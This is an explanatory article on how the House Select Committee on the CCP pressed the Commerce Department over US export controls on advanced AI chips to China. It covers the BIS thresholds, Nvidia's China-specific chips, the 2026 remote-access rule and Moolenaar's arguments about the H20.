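# The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and AI chip export controls

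## What is the committee, and how do the chip export rules work?

The Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), or the Select Committee on China, is an investigative committee of the US House of Representatives. Since 2023 it has pressed the Commerce Department to make it harder for China to obtain advanced AI chips, especially those designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. Such chips supply much of the world's compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. The United States restricts their sale to China through export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The committee cannot change these controls itself.

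### Origins and leadership

Republicans won the House in the 2022 midterm elections, and their leaders introduced the committee's founding resolution shortly after taking power, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *US House of Representatives Forms Select Committee on US-China Economic Competition* (2023). The House adopted it on January 10, 2023. Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin, who became the first chairman, spoke for it on the floor that day. The diplomat George Kennan once called the Soviet threat probably the greatest task American diplomacy would ever face. Gallagher argued in *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition* (2023) that the Chinese Communist Party is an even greater test, because of its aggression, its economic strength and the entanglement of the American and Chinese economies.

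John Moolenaar, a Republican from Michigan, succeeded Gallagher as chairman in April 2024 (Wikipedia, *United States House Select Committee on Strategic Competition*). The House re-established the committee when a new Congress began in January 2025, and Speaker Johnson's office confirmed the following month that Moolenaar would stay on (*The Select Committee will continue under the leadership of Chairman John Moolenaar*, 2025).

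The ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) was at first Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, who announced his departure in Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi to Step Down as Ranking Member of House Select Committee* (2026). Ro Khanna of California took over in January 2026 and still holds the post. Khanna's interests extend somewhat beyond chip sales. In September 2026, after a congressional hearing on a binding US-China agreement about catastrophic AI risks, he began pressing leading Chinese AI companies, according to Select Committee on the CCP Democrats.

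Each new Congress must renew the committee for it to continue, and the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will decide whether to renew it, since they won the House in November 2026 and have nominated Hakeem Jeffries for speaker, as PBS News' *Democrats nominate Hakeem Jeffries to become House speaker, a historic first* (2026) reported. In the Select Committee on the CCP's press release *Moolenaar* (2026), Moolenaar asked them to keep the committee. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee* (2026), by Rush Doshi and Michael Wessel, also asks them to keep it, but with a new mandate that gives more attention to American industry, human rights and alliances, and leaves some room for cooperation with Beijing.

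### What it can and cannot do

The U.S. House resolution that created the committee, *H. Res. 11* (2023), allows it only to investigate and recommend policy. The committee has no legislative jurisdiction and may not "take legislative action on any bill or resolution", so it cannot amend a bill and vote to send it to the full House (a process called markup). If it adopts a legislative proposal, it must send the text within 30 days to the relevant standing committees, the permanent committees that handle bills.

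The committee cannot legislate, but it otherwise has the authorities of a standing committee, including the power to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025) confirms that both the limit and the subpoena power apply to the renewed committee. In 2023 the House told the committee to investigate the Party's "economic, technological, and security progress". When it renewed the committee in 2025, it asked for recommendations on countering the Party's threats to the United States and its allies, and added ideological threats to the list. The Speaker may appoint up to 24 members, 11 of them in consultation with the minority leader.

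The Select Committee on the CCP's *Committee Rules* delegate the subpoena power to the chairman, so Moolenaar can issue a subpoena without a vote of the members or the consent of the ranking member. A formal committee report does need a majority vote. Witnesses at hearings testify under oath, and the minority can call at least one of its own. The rules also adopt the House's regulations on depositions, which allow sworn questioning outside a hearing. Even the threat of a subpoena can be useful. In November 2026 the committee publicly gave Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, about a day to accept a request from three House committees or be subpoenaed, and four days later it posted a date for the meeting. Votewiser's *John R. Moolenaar MI Republican Representative* reproduces the posts.

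The committee can force a company to produce its records, but it cannot make BIS change a threshold, and it cannot send the House a bill that would. Most of its work on chips consists of hearings, interviews, investigative reports, and letters to the Commerce Department and to companies. Members who want a law can introduce a bill, as any representative can, and the House refers it to the committee with jurisdiction, which for export controls is mainly the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They can also try to add the text to a bill already moving through Congress, such as the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill.

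Doshi and Wessel concede that the committee overlaps with Foreign Affairs and Armed Services, but they think it benefits from not having to mark up bills. It can look at trade, technology, finance and defense together, while a standing committee sees only the part of China policy within its own jurisdiction. They credit it with giving other committees a head start on limits to American investment in China and on the BIOSECURE Act. That seems fair, though it also means that every success depends on others acting.

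### From chip to license

A company that wants to ship AI processors to a customer in China must first classify them using the Commerce Control List, a BIS catalog that gives each kind of controlled item a number and a technical description. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them fall under 4A090. A chip that narrowly misses an entry's description is outside that entry, though another entry may still cover it, so much of the argument has been about the numerical limits in the descriptions.

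The company next checks the destination. Each entry gives the reasons for control and the countries for which each reason triggers a license requirement. For 3A090 the main reason is "regional stability", and China has been among the countries covered from the start. Some shipments qualify for a license exception, which lets the company export without a license under stated conditions. Otherwise the company applies for a license, and BIS reviews the application with the other agencies involved in export controls.

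BIS judges applications under a review policy published in advance, and the policy often decides the outcome. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its merits, with no leaning toward refusal. There is also a presumption of approval. Changing the policy from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review can open a market even if the technical thresholds stay the same.

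American controls also cover certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, under what BIS calls foreign direct product rules. It therefore makes little difference that most of these chips are made in Taiwan. The 2022 rule added two new foreign direct product rules, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers.

The committee cannot legislate, but BIS can change the rules quickly and on its own. It issued the main chip rules as interim final rules, which it puts into force first and revises after public comment. When companies complained about the lack of notice in 2022, BIS replied that a delay of six months would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire equipment and stockpile parts. If the committee writes to Commerce asking for a tighter threshold, Commerce can therefore make the change without Congress. BIS must also by law withhold much licensing information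 from the public, with limited exceptions for requests from congressional committees "of appropriate jurisdiction". Foreign Affairs plainly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a committee without legislative jurisdiction does.

### The rule of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the first broad controls on AI chips for China on October 7, 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS cited China's use of advanced computing for military decision-making, for designing and testing nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and for surveillance. Most applications to send the chips to China would face a presumption of denial.

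In the control list entry that the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote, a chip had to meet two conditions at once:

- processing performance: bit length × TOPS of 4,800 or more
- interconnect bandwidth: 600 gigabytes per second or more

TOPS stands for trillions of operations per second. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip processes. Chips can do more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones, so multiplying TOPS by bit length makes different modes of the same chip comparable. In BIS's example, a chip reaches the threshold of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If the modes give different results, the highest one counts. The exporter takes the speed from the maker's manual or brochure, but must use the figure for dense calculations, not sparse ones, in which the chip gains speed by skipping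 zeros.

Interconnect bandwidth is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass intermediate results to one another, so slow links can leave fast processors idle. BIS counted the total rate in both directions across all of a chip's connections except those to its working memory. Neither test included memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads and writes that memory, although it often limits inference (running a trained model).

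3A090 applied only to chips that met both its processing-speed and link-speed thresholds. A chipmaker could therefore cut the links to below 600 gigabytes per second, without slowing the processor, and sell the chip to China without needing a license under 3A090. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800.

### The rule of October 2023

A year later BIS dropped the interconnect test altogether, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023. BIS explained that chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. The new test has two measures:

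- total processing performance (TPP) = bit length × TOPS, the old speed measure under a new name and with clearer instructions for calculating it
- performance density = TPP ÷ the area of the chip in square millimeters

Density is there to catch chips that are small but fast. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 is well under the old line of 4,800, but if it measures only 300 square millimeters its density is about 6.7, and a buyer could make up for the lower speed of each chip by linking more of them. BIS sorted chips into two tiers, and for a data-center chip going to China they worked like this:

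| Tier | TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any | License, presumption of denial |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, presumption of denial |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |

Advance notice refers to a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter tells BIS about the sale and may ship if BIS and the other agencies do not object within 25 calendar days. The exception is not available for military users. BIS exempted from the controls chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming chips, as long as their TPP is below 4,800. Faster gaming chips could go to China under the notice procedure.

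A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need an area of more than 1,500 square millimeters to escape both tiers, far larger than the biggest single piece of silicon that chipmakers can print in one exposure. A chip just under 2,400 needs only about 750 square millimeters, which is large but feasible. The practical ceiling for an unrestricted data-center chip on one piece of silicon was therefore a TPP slightly below 2,400, with no limit on its links or memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H20 was just under that ceiling.

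The 2022 chip controls had covered China and Macau. The 2023 rule also required licenses for exports to a longer list of countries where BIS saw a risk of diversion, meaning resale or transfer onward to China. BIS would generally presume approval for those countries, but it presumed denial for China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo.

BIS also added a test based on where the buyer is headquartered. An exporter needs a license to send the chips anywhere in the world if it knows they are going to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up data centers abroad and training their models there. But the test applies to the delivery of chips, so it doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents time on somebody else's chips in, say, Malaysia. BIS saw this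 problem, known as remote access, and in 2023 it asked cloud companies for comments on further rules, including checks on their customers.

### Later changes

- December 2024: BIS added controls on more chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, as the Bureau of Industry and Security summarized it.
- January 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* revised the chip controls again and put the first controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.
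- May 2025: the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it would rescind that framework.
- January 2026: BIS moved some chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, to case-by-case review, with conditions in the Federal Register that cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half its US volume.
- November 2026: BIS took up remote access in a rule of its own.

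## Which loopholes did it ask Commerce to close, and what became of each request?

Between July 2023 and August 2026, the committee's leaders sent at least five letters about gaps in the controls, four to the Commerce Department and one to the White House. BIS later closed or narrowed most of these gaps, though often by a different method than the committee had proposed. It took more than three years to address remote access.

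### Chips redesigned to fit under the limit

Nvidia's A100 does 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 8 × 624 = 4,992, slightly over the 2022 limit of 4,800. Its links carry 600 gigabytes per second, equal to the other limit. The A100 met both conditions, so it needed a license. For the A800, Nvidia kept the same processor and cut the links to 400 gigabytes per second. It met only one condition, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a license. Nvidia then made the H800 from the newer H100 in the same way.

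| Chip | TPP | Links (gigabytes per second) | License for China, 2022 rule | License for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |

Slower links between chips are a handicap in training one model on thousands of chips, but the A800 was as fast as the A100 on jobs that fit on a single chip. According to a Reuters story in Malay Mail, the China versions were still fast enough to be useful for building AI systems. Intel had by then announced its own chip for the Chinese market.

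On July 28, 2023, Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi (2023) wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about these workarounds. They asked her to lower the limit of 600 enough "to prevent clever engineering that bypasses the regulations" and sought "consideration of other relevant parameters", which they did not name. Any limit of 400 or less would have caught the A800 and the H800. Nvidia could then have slowed the links again, though each reduction would have made the chips worse for training.

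BIS instead dropped the link test in October 2023, so the A800 and H800 needed a license because of their TPP alone. BIS presented the new rules as closing loopholes, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The only redesign left was to slow the processor itself, which Nvidia did with the H20.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

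A Chinese company that rents chips abroad sends its data and code over the network and downloads the trained model. The chips never move, and under American law this was not an export. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

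In the same July 2023 letter, Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi asked Commerce only to "closely consider" measures to stop Chinese companies from outsourcing their computing to cloud services. By October, Gallagher was asking BIS to make cloud computing subject to licensing. BIS asked the industry for comments that month but did not issue a rule on remote access for another three years.

Members of Congress meanwhile tried to change the law. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and three colleagues from both parties introduced the first Remote Access Security Act, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *China Cloud Access Targeted*. None of the four was a leader of the committee. Lawler reintroduced the bill in the next Congress as H.R. 2683. This time the original cosponsors included Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). The bill would let BIS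 require licenses for remote access to controlled items and penalize violations, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). Caixin Global's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reported that the House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026.

Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden sponsored a Senate version. According to MyChesCo's *Senators Target Cloud Loophole as AI and Chip Security Risks Mount*, McCormick argued that current law gave BIS no authority to require a license when somebody trains a model on rented chips.

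Moolenaar took a larger role in a second bill, the Cloud Security Act, which he and the New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer introduced on June 26, 2026. It concerns Chinese customers who rent from American cloud companies, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026). Moolenaar described the duty it would place on these companies as "simply verifying the identity of their users" (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole*).

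BIS then acted without waiting for either bill, releasing an interim final rule on November 16, 2026, that took effect on November 19. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) still controls the chips, not the rental. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. This avoids much of McCormick's objection, because BIS has always had authority over where chips go and what buyers use them for.

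The threshold for a significant volume is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 2,400 A100s or 760 H100s, so a data center can still rent a Chinese company several hundred powerful chips without a license. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a larger job between sites that it has networked to work as one, because BIS adds their TPP together. A Chinese company could perhaps rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators, but training a single large model that way would be difficult.

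A data center that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after it has received its chips also needs a license. One that was already doing so has 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review the applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

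The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

This is most, but not all, of what the committee had asked for. Gallagher wanted cloud computing to need a license, but BIS regulates only large volumes. Because the control depends on an export or a transfer abroad, it also appears to miss Chinese customers who rent chips located in the United States. The Cloud Security Act would cover some of those customers.

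### Weak enforcement

Gallagher sent his second letter on the chip rules to President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, rather than to Commerce. He wrote it with Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and it was dated October 6, 2023 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). They argued that export controls were sound policy but that BIS was failing to carry it out. They also wrote that BIS seemed to listen more to the companies it regulates than to Congress.

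McCaul and Gallagher's main example was SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, whose recent progress Raimondo had called "deeply disturbing". They traced that progress to BIS decisions going back to 2007, including the removal of controls on some chipmaking tools in 2015. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, which meant its suppliers needed a license, but McCaul and Gallagher considered the licensing policy it adopted full of loopholes.

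They made four demands:

- update the October 2022 rules and issue them in final form
- impose full blocking sanctions on SMIC and Huawei, which would cut both off from American technology and the American financial system
- require licenses for cloud computing
- enforce the 60-day rule for companies on the Unverified List

The last of these concerns the Unverified List, where BIS puts a company when it cannot confirm who the company is or what it does with American goods. The restrictions are milder than those of the Entity List. McCaul and Gallagher wrote that under BIS's own policy, a company that has not had a successful check within 60 days should move automatically to the Entity List. Yet in August 2023 BIS removed 27 companies that had been on the Unverified List for an average of 728 days, and several of them supplied the PLA. If that average is right, BIS was not enforcing the 60-day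 deadline. The removals themselves do not prove leniency, since a company can also leave the list because BIS has finally managed to check it.

BIS partly met the first demand eleven days later, when it released three rules, summarized in National Law Review, on chips, chipmaking equipment and additions to the Entity List. The chip and equipment rules were interim final rules, not final ones. BIS only asked for comments on cloud computing. The demand about SMIC failed, and more than a year later the company could still get licenses for some American equipment. It is unclear whether the letter changed anything about the Unverified List.

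### Controls on one factory at a time

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, has been on the Entity List since 2019 and responded by having its own chips made. On October 16, 2024, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Raimondo about a "clandestine network" of chipmakers that bought American equipment and worked for Huawei, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Call for Ending Flow of Chipmaking Equipment*. One of these companies, PXW, was on the Entity List. Its "sister companies" Pengxinxu, SwaySure and Qingdao SiEn were not, although news reports had already described their ties to Huawei. American toolmakers could therefore supply them but not PXW. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked Commerce to cut off the equipment.

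Less than seven weeks later, on December 2, BIS listed all three, along with more than 100 Chinese makers of chip tools. But Bloomberg reported that Qingdao SiEn would face a presumption of denial, while for the other two, BIS would apply case-by-case review to technology that its broader controls did not already cover.

Moolenaar responded that week with a letter, which the committee published on December 5 as *Moolenaar Urges Raimondo to Close Dangerous Loopholes in New Export Control Rules* (2024). He welcomed the new controls on high-bandwidth memory and the listings, which he noted the committee had called for. Most of the letter is about SMIC. BIS had set a different policy for each of the company's factories. The Beijing plant faced a presumption of denial, while the Shanghai plant could get items for making chips on 200-millimeter wafers, an older and smaller size of silicon disc.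 The Shenzhen plant had a third policy.

Equipment and wafers can move, which undermines this approach. Moolenaar cited a report that SMIC had built a "wafer bridge" between two of its facilities, one under strict controls and one under looser controls. An exporter could lawfully ship a tool to the less restricted facility, and SMIC could use it on wafers from the other. Moolenaar also objected that BIS had left out ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company trying to make the kind of memory that BIS had just restricted. According to Bloomberg, some Biden officials had wanted to list it.

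One argument for separate treatment is that American toolmakers sell a lot of equipment for older kinds of chips, and a ban on the whole company would end those sales too. Krishnamoorthi, who had signed the October letter, was satisfied with the December rule and said its targeted measures would hurt China's ability to make advanced chips. Commerce said only that it had received Moolenaar's letter and would respond through the appropriate channels. Moolenaar also asked Commerce to preserve its documents so that the incoming Trump administration could look for other loopholes.

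In 2025, the Trump administration moved toward controls on whole companies with a rule that extended restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, but then suspended it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the suspension to end on November 9, 2026, unless the bureau extended it.

### Subsidiaries abroad and checks by chipmakers

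BIS created the last two gaps by accident. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing plan, moved this requirement for the most powerful chips into a new part of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters could not tell whether the older requirement still applied (Crowell & Moring, 2026). If it did not, Nvidia could sell its best chips to a Chinese company's data center in Singapore without a license.

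BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026, stating that the requirement had applied all along. The guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had. It is unclear how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought in the intervening year, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

On August 6, 2026, Moolenaar thanked Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, for the guidance and asked him to clear up a similar doubt about the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, and the largest is TSMC in Taiwan. In his letter, Moolenaar retold the case that led to the rule (House Select Committee on China, 2026). A Chinese design company called Sophgo ordered about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC as if the chips were its own, then passed them to Huawei. Huawei obtained millions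 of the TSMC-made chips, and in October 2024 researchers at the firm TechInsights found them inside its Ascend AI processors.

TSMC could be fooled because a customer could lie about what a chip did and who would use it. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reversed the burden of proof in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A foundry must now presume that any chip made with 16-nanometer or more advanced technology is a restricted AI chip, with several exceptions, such as when BIS has approved the designer. But the worldwide license requirement behind this presumption first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS was no longer enforcing, so a foundry might conclude that it could ship to an unapproved designer outside China without the checks.

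Moolenaar wrote that, as far as the committee knew, TSMC and others had kept following the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was also still administering it. In April 2026, its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers until December 31 to apply for approval. The danger was therefore mainly that a foundry might later use the ambiguity as a defense. Moolenaar suggested to Kessler that BIS either issue guidance like that of May 31 or formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide license requirement for foundries.

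The remote-access rule of November 2026 came closer to the second. BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the foundries' presumption, and it gave designers in countries where advanced chips need a license fewer ways to overcome it. BIS also removed the worldwide license requirement, and neither its summary nor Morrison Foerster's lists a new one for foundries. Moolenaar got the clarity he wanted, but the rule's geographic reach was narrower than he had suggested.

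### Did the committee cause any of this?

The sequence of letters and rules makes the committee look more influential than the evidence supports. In June 2023, a month before the first letter, Reuters reported that officials were considering a test based on processing speed alone, and BIS adopted that test in October. Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi had also asked for a limit on links, which BIS did not adopt. Their letter may have helped officials resist lobbying by the chief executives of Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm, who had pressed their case to the administration in Washington the week before, but there is no sign that the officials were about to give way. BIS could hardly have written three long technical rules in the eleven days after the letter to Sullivan.

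The strongest evidence that the committee influenced BIS is the listing of Huawei's suppliers. The committee named three companies, and BIS listed all three within seven weeks. But reporters had identified the companies first, and BIS gave two of them easier terms than the committee wanted. The committee's letter probably helped, though BIS has not said so.

The record doesn't show that the committee asked for the May 2026 guidance. Moolenaar thanked Kessler for it but didn't say the committee had requested it. His August letter did ask BIS to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS later did, but BIS had already announced in May 2025 that it would.

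The remote-access rule is the largest of these changes and the hardest to credit to anyone in Congress. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. (An executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in such documents.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's article, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Most of the committee's letters had gone to Commerce, which says it did not write the rule.

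The rule came out days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to that scandal. The scandal may well explain why the rule came out that week, but it does little to explain the contents, which run to 132 pages according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Wiley's lawyers called the rule "long-awaited", and the House had voted for controls on remote access by a huge margin ten months before.

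That vote is probably the strongest evidence that pressure from Congress mattered, but the committee was only one source of that pressure. Lawler led the bill, McCaul had signed the earlier demand for cloud licensing, and senators from both parties had joined in. In the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the new rule as "an important step" and did not claim credit for it.

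## Why does it say that chip sales to China are dangerous, and does the argument hold?

The committee's case against selling AI chips to China has four steps:

1. A country's compute limits the AI it can build and run.
2. China can't make enough good chips itself.
3. American chips would fill the gap.
4. The resulting AI would serve the PLA.

The evidence that China is short of chips is strong, and the more serious objections are about how much the shortage holds it back. The evidence about the PLA is thin. Moolenaar made the case against the sales most fully in letters to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick during the disputes over Nvidia's H20 in the summer of 2025 and its H200 that winter.

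### The H20 and why memory matters

The H20 does 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That gives it a TPP of 2,368, less than a sixth of the H100's. But Nvidia gave it plenty of memory bandwidth, which the 2023 limits did not cover.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Suppose the weights take up 80 gigabytes and the chip reads 4,000 gigabytes per second. It can read all the weights 50 times a second, so a single user gets at most 50 tokens per second, and a faster processor wouldn't help. Serving many users together produces more tokens per reading, up to a point. In training, the chip works on thousands of tokens per reading, so processing speed matters much more.

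This is why the H20 can be about 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference but far worse at training, according to *The H20 Problem* from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Developers now also use inference to build models, both to generate training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Reasoning models also give better answers when they can use more compute at inference. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* makes the same case for controlling inference chips.

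Leicht, in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, replies that a country with only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model, so the H20 is "a chip for deployment, not development". The distinction is reasonable, but China has other chips too, and Tencent appears to have trained a large model on H20s. Leicht also thinks Beijing would take a ban as a sign that Washington wants to hold back China's growth in general.

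### The ban and its reversal

By April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s. The Institute for Progress estimated that these orders amounted to about 1.3 million chips, on top of roughly a million already in China. The US government then stopped the exports by telling Nvidia that they breached its restrictions on supercomputers. Nvidia disclosed the ban on April 15, the day before the date on the committee's report about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, although the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025) says the ban "closely followed" that report.

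In July the administration changed its mind. Shortly after Huang met Trump, Nvidia announced that it would apply for licenses again and had assurances that it would get them, The Hill reported. Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over rare earths and stressed that China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip.

Moolenaar considered that the wrong comparison. In a letter that the House Select Committee on China (2025) released on July 18, he argued that Commerce should compare the H20 with the chips China can make in large numbers. Under Secretary Kessler had told Congress in June that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. Moolenaar compared this with 14 million AI chips that American companies would deploy that year. The 14 million is hard to reconcile with Huang's statement that Nvidia would make four to five million, though it may include other companies' chips.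 Even by Huang's figure, Nvidia would make at least 20 times as many chips as Huawei.

Moolenaar exaggerated when he wrote that the H20 "significantly outperforms anything" Chinese chipmakers could produce. The H20 was better at inference, but Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, comes close to the H100 on paper, so the Huawei chip's processor is several times as fast as the H20's.

### Do 4,550 H20s make a supercomputer?

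Moolenaar also wrote that Tencent had "almost certainly" trained its Hunyuan-Large model on a machine that meets the US legal definition of a supercomputer, which would take roughly 4,550 H20s. Exporters need a license to supply chips for such a machine in China.

The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that fits in 41,600 cubic feet and reaches either 100 petaflops in double precision (64-bit) or 200 petaflops in single precision (32-bit). A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, or 1,000 teraflops. An H20 does 44 teraflops in standard 32-bit arithmetic, so it takes about 4,545 of them to reach 200 petaflops (200,000 ÷ 44). Moolenaar's number is right on that basis.

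Moolenaar cited *The H20 Problem*, which gives a figure of only about 2,700 chips. The Institute for Progress based its calculation on 74 teraflops per chip in TF32, a faster Nvidia format that keeps fewer digits (200,000 ÷ 74 ≈ 2,703). Whether TF32 counts as single precision is debatable, so Moolenaar's figure of 4,550 is safer. Either cluster would be small enough. The Institute for Progress estimated that 2,703 chips would need 15,295 cubic feet, including the aisles, and at the same spacing 4,550 would need about 26,000.

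The legal threshold is based on 32-bit performance, which matters little for AI. Developers mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. An H20 does 148 teraflops at 16 bits and 296 at 8 bits, so 4,550 of them reach about 673 petaflops at 16 bits. Crossing the threshold doesn't suddenly change what an AI developer can do, and the threshold doesn't account for memory bandwidth.

Moolenaar's higher threshold does weaken his claim about Tencent. The Institute for Progress started from a reported training total of 3.5 × 10²⁴ calculations. It worked out that fewer than 2,700 H20s would have needed four to nine months, which seemed implausibly slow. With 4,550 chips running at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, the time is

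3.5 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4,550 × 148 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about five months. At 90 percent it is just over two. Tencent could therefore have trained the model on a cluster below Moolenaar's own line. The Institute for Progress also noted that Tencent's published instructions for H20s cover only fine-tuning, the later adjustment of a trained model. "Quite possibly" would have been fairer than "almost certainly".

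### A formula for permitted sales

Moolenaar did not ask for a ban on all sales. In July he proposed a "floating technical benchmark" slightly above China's own chips, and on August 25 he developed it into a "rolling technical threshold", in another letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025). It has two limits:

- **Per chip:** American companies could sell chips up to marginally better than the best that China can make itself at a commercially relevant scale.
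- **Per country:** China's total compute, counting both its own chips and imports, should stay at or below 10 percent of the American total.

Under Moolenaar's proposal, the intelligence agencies would assess China's chips every year, and BIS would set the threshold using TPP, performance density, interconnect bandwidth and memory bandwidth. Moolenaar wrote that BIS already used all four, but its published thresholds for AI chips at the time included only TPP and performance density. He wanted the same limit to apply to chips that Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies. His bill, H.R. 8306, would set the threshold in law at 110 percent of what an adversary can produce at scale, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar proposes semiconductor controls for exports to China*.

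Moolenaar accepts part of Nvidia's argument. He said that selling such chips would let American companies "retain market share, shape software ecosystems and set global AI norms", as Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025) reported. He disagrees with Nvidia about how good the chips should be and how many to sell.

The formula is hard to apply because Moolenaar does not explain in his letter how to combine the four measures. The H20, for example, is worse than Huawei's 910C on TPP but better at inference. Applying the formula also requires knowing where Huawei's chips were made, since a processor made in Taiwan shouldn't count as one that China can make.

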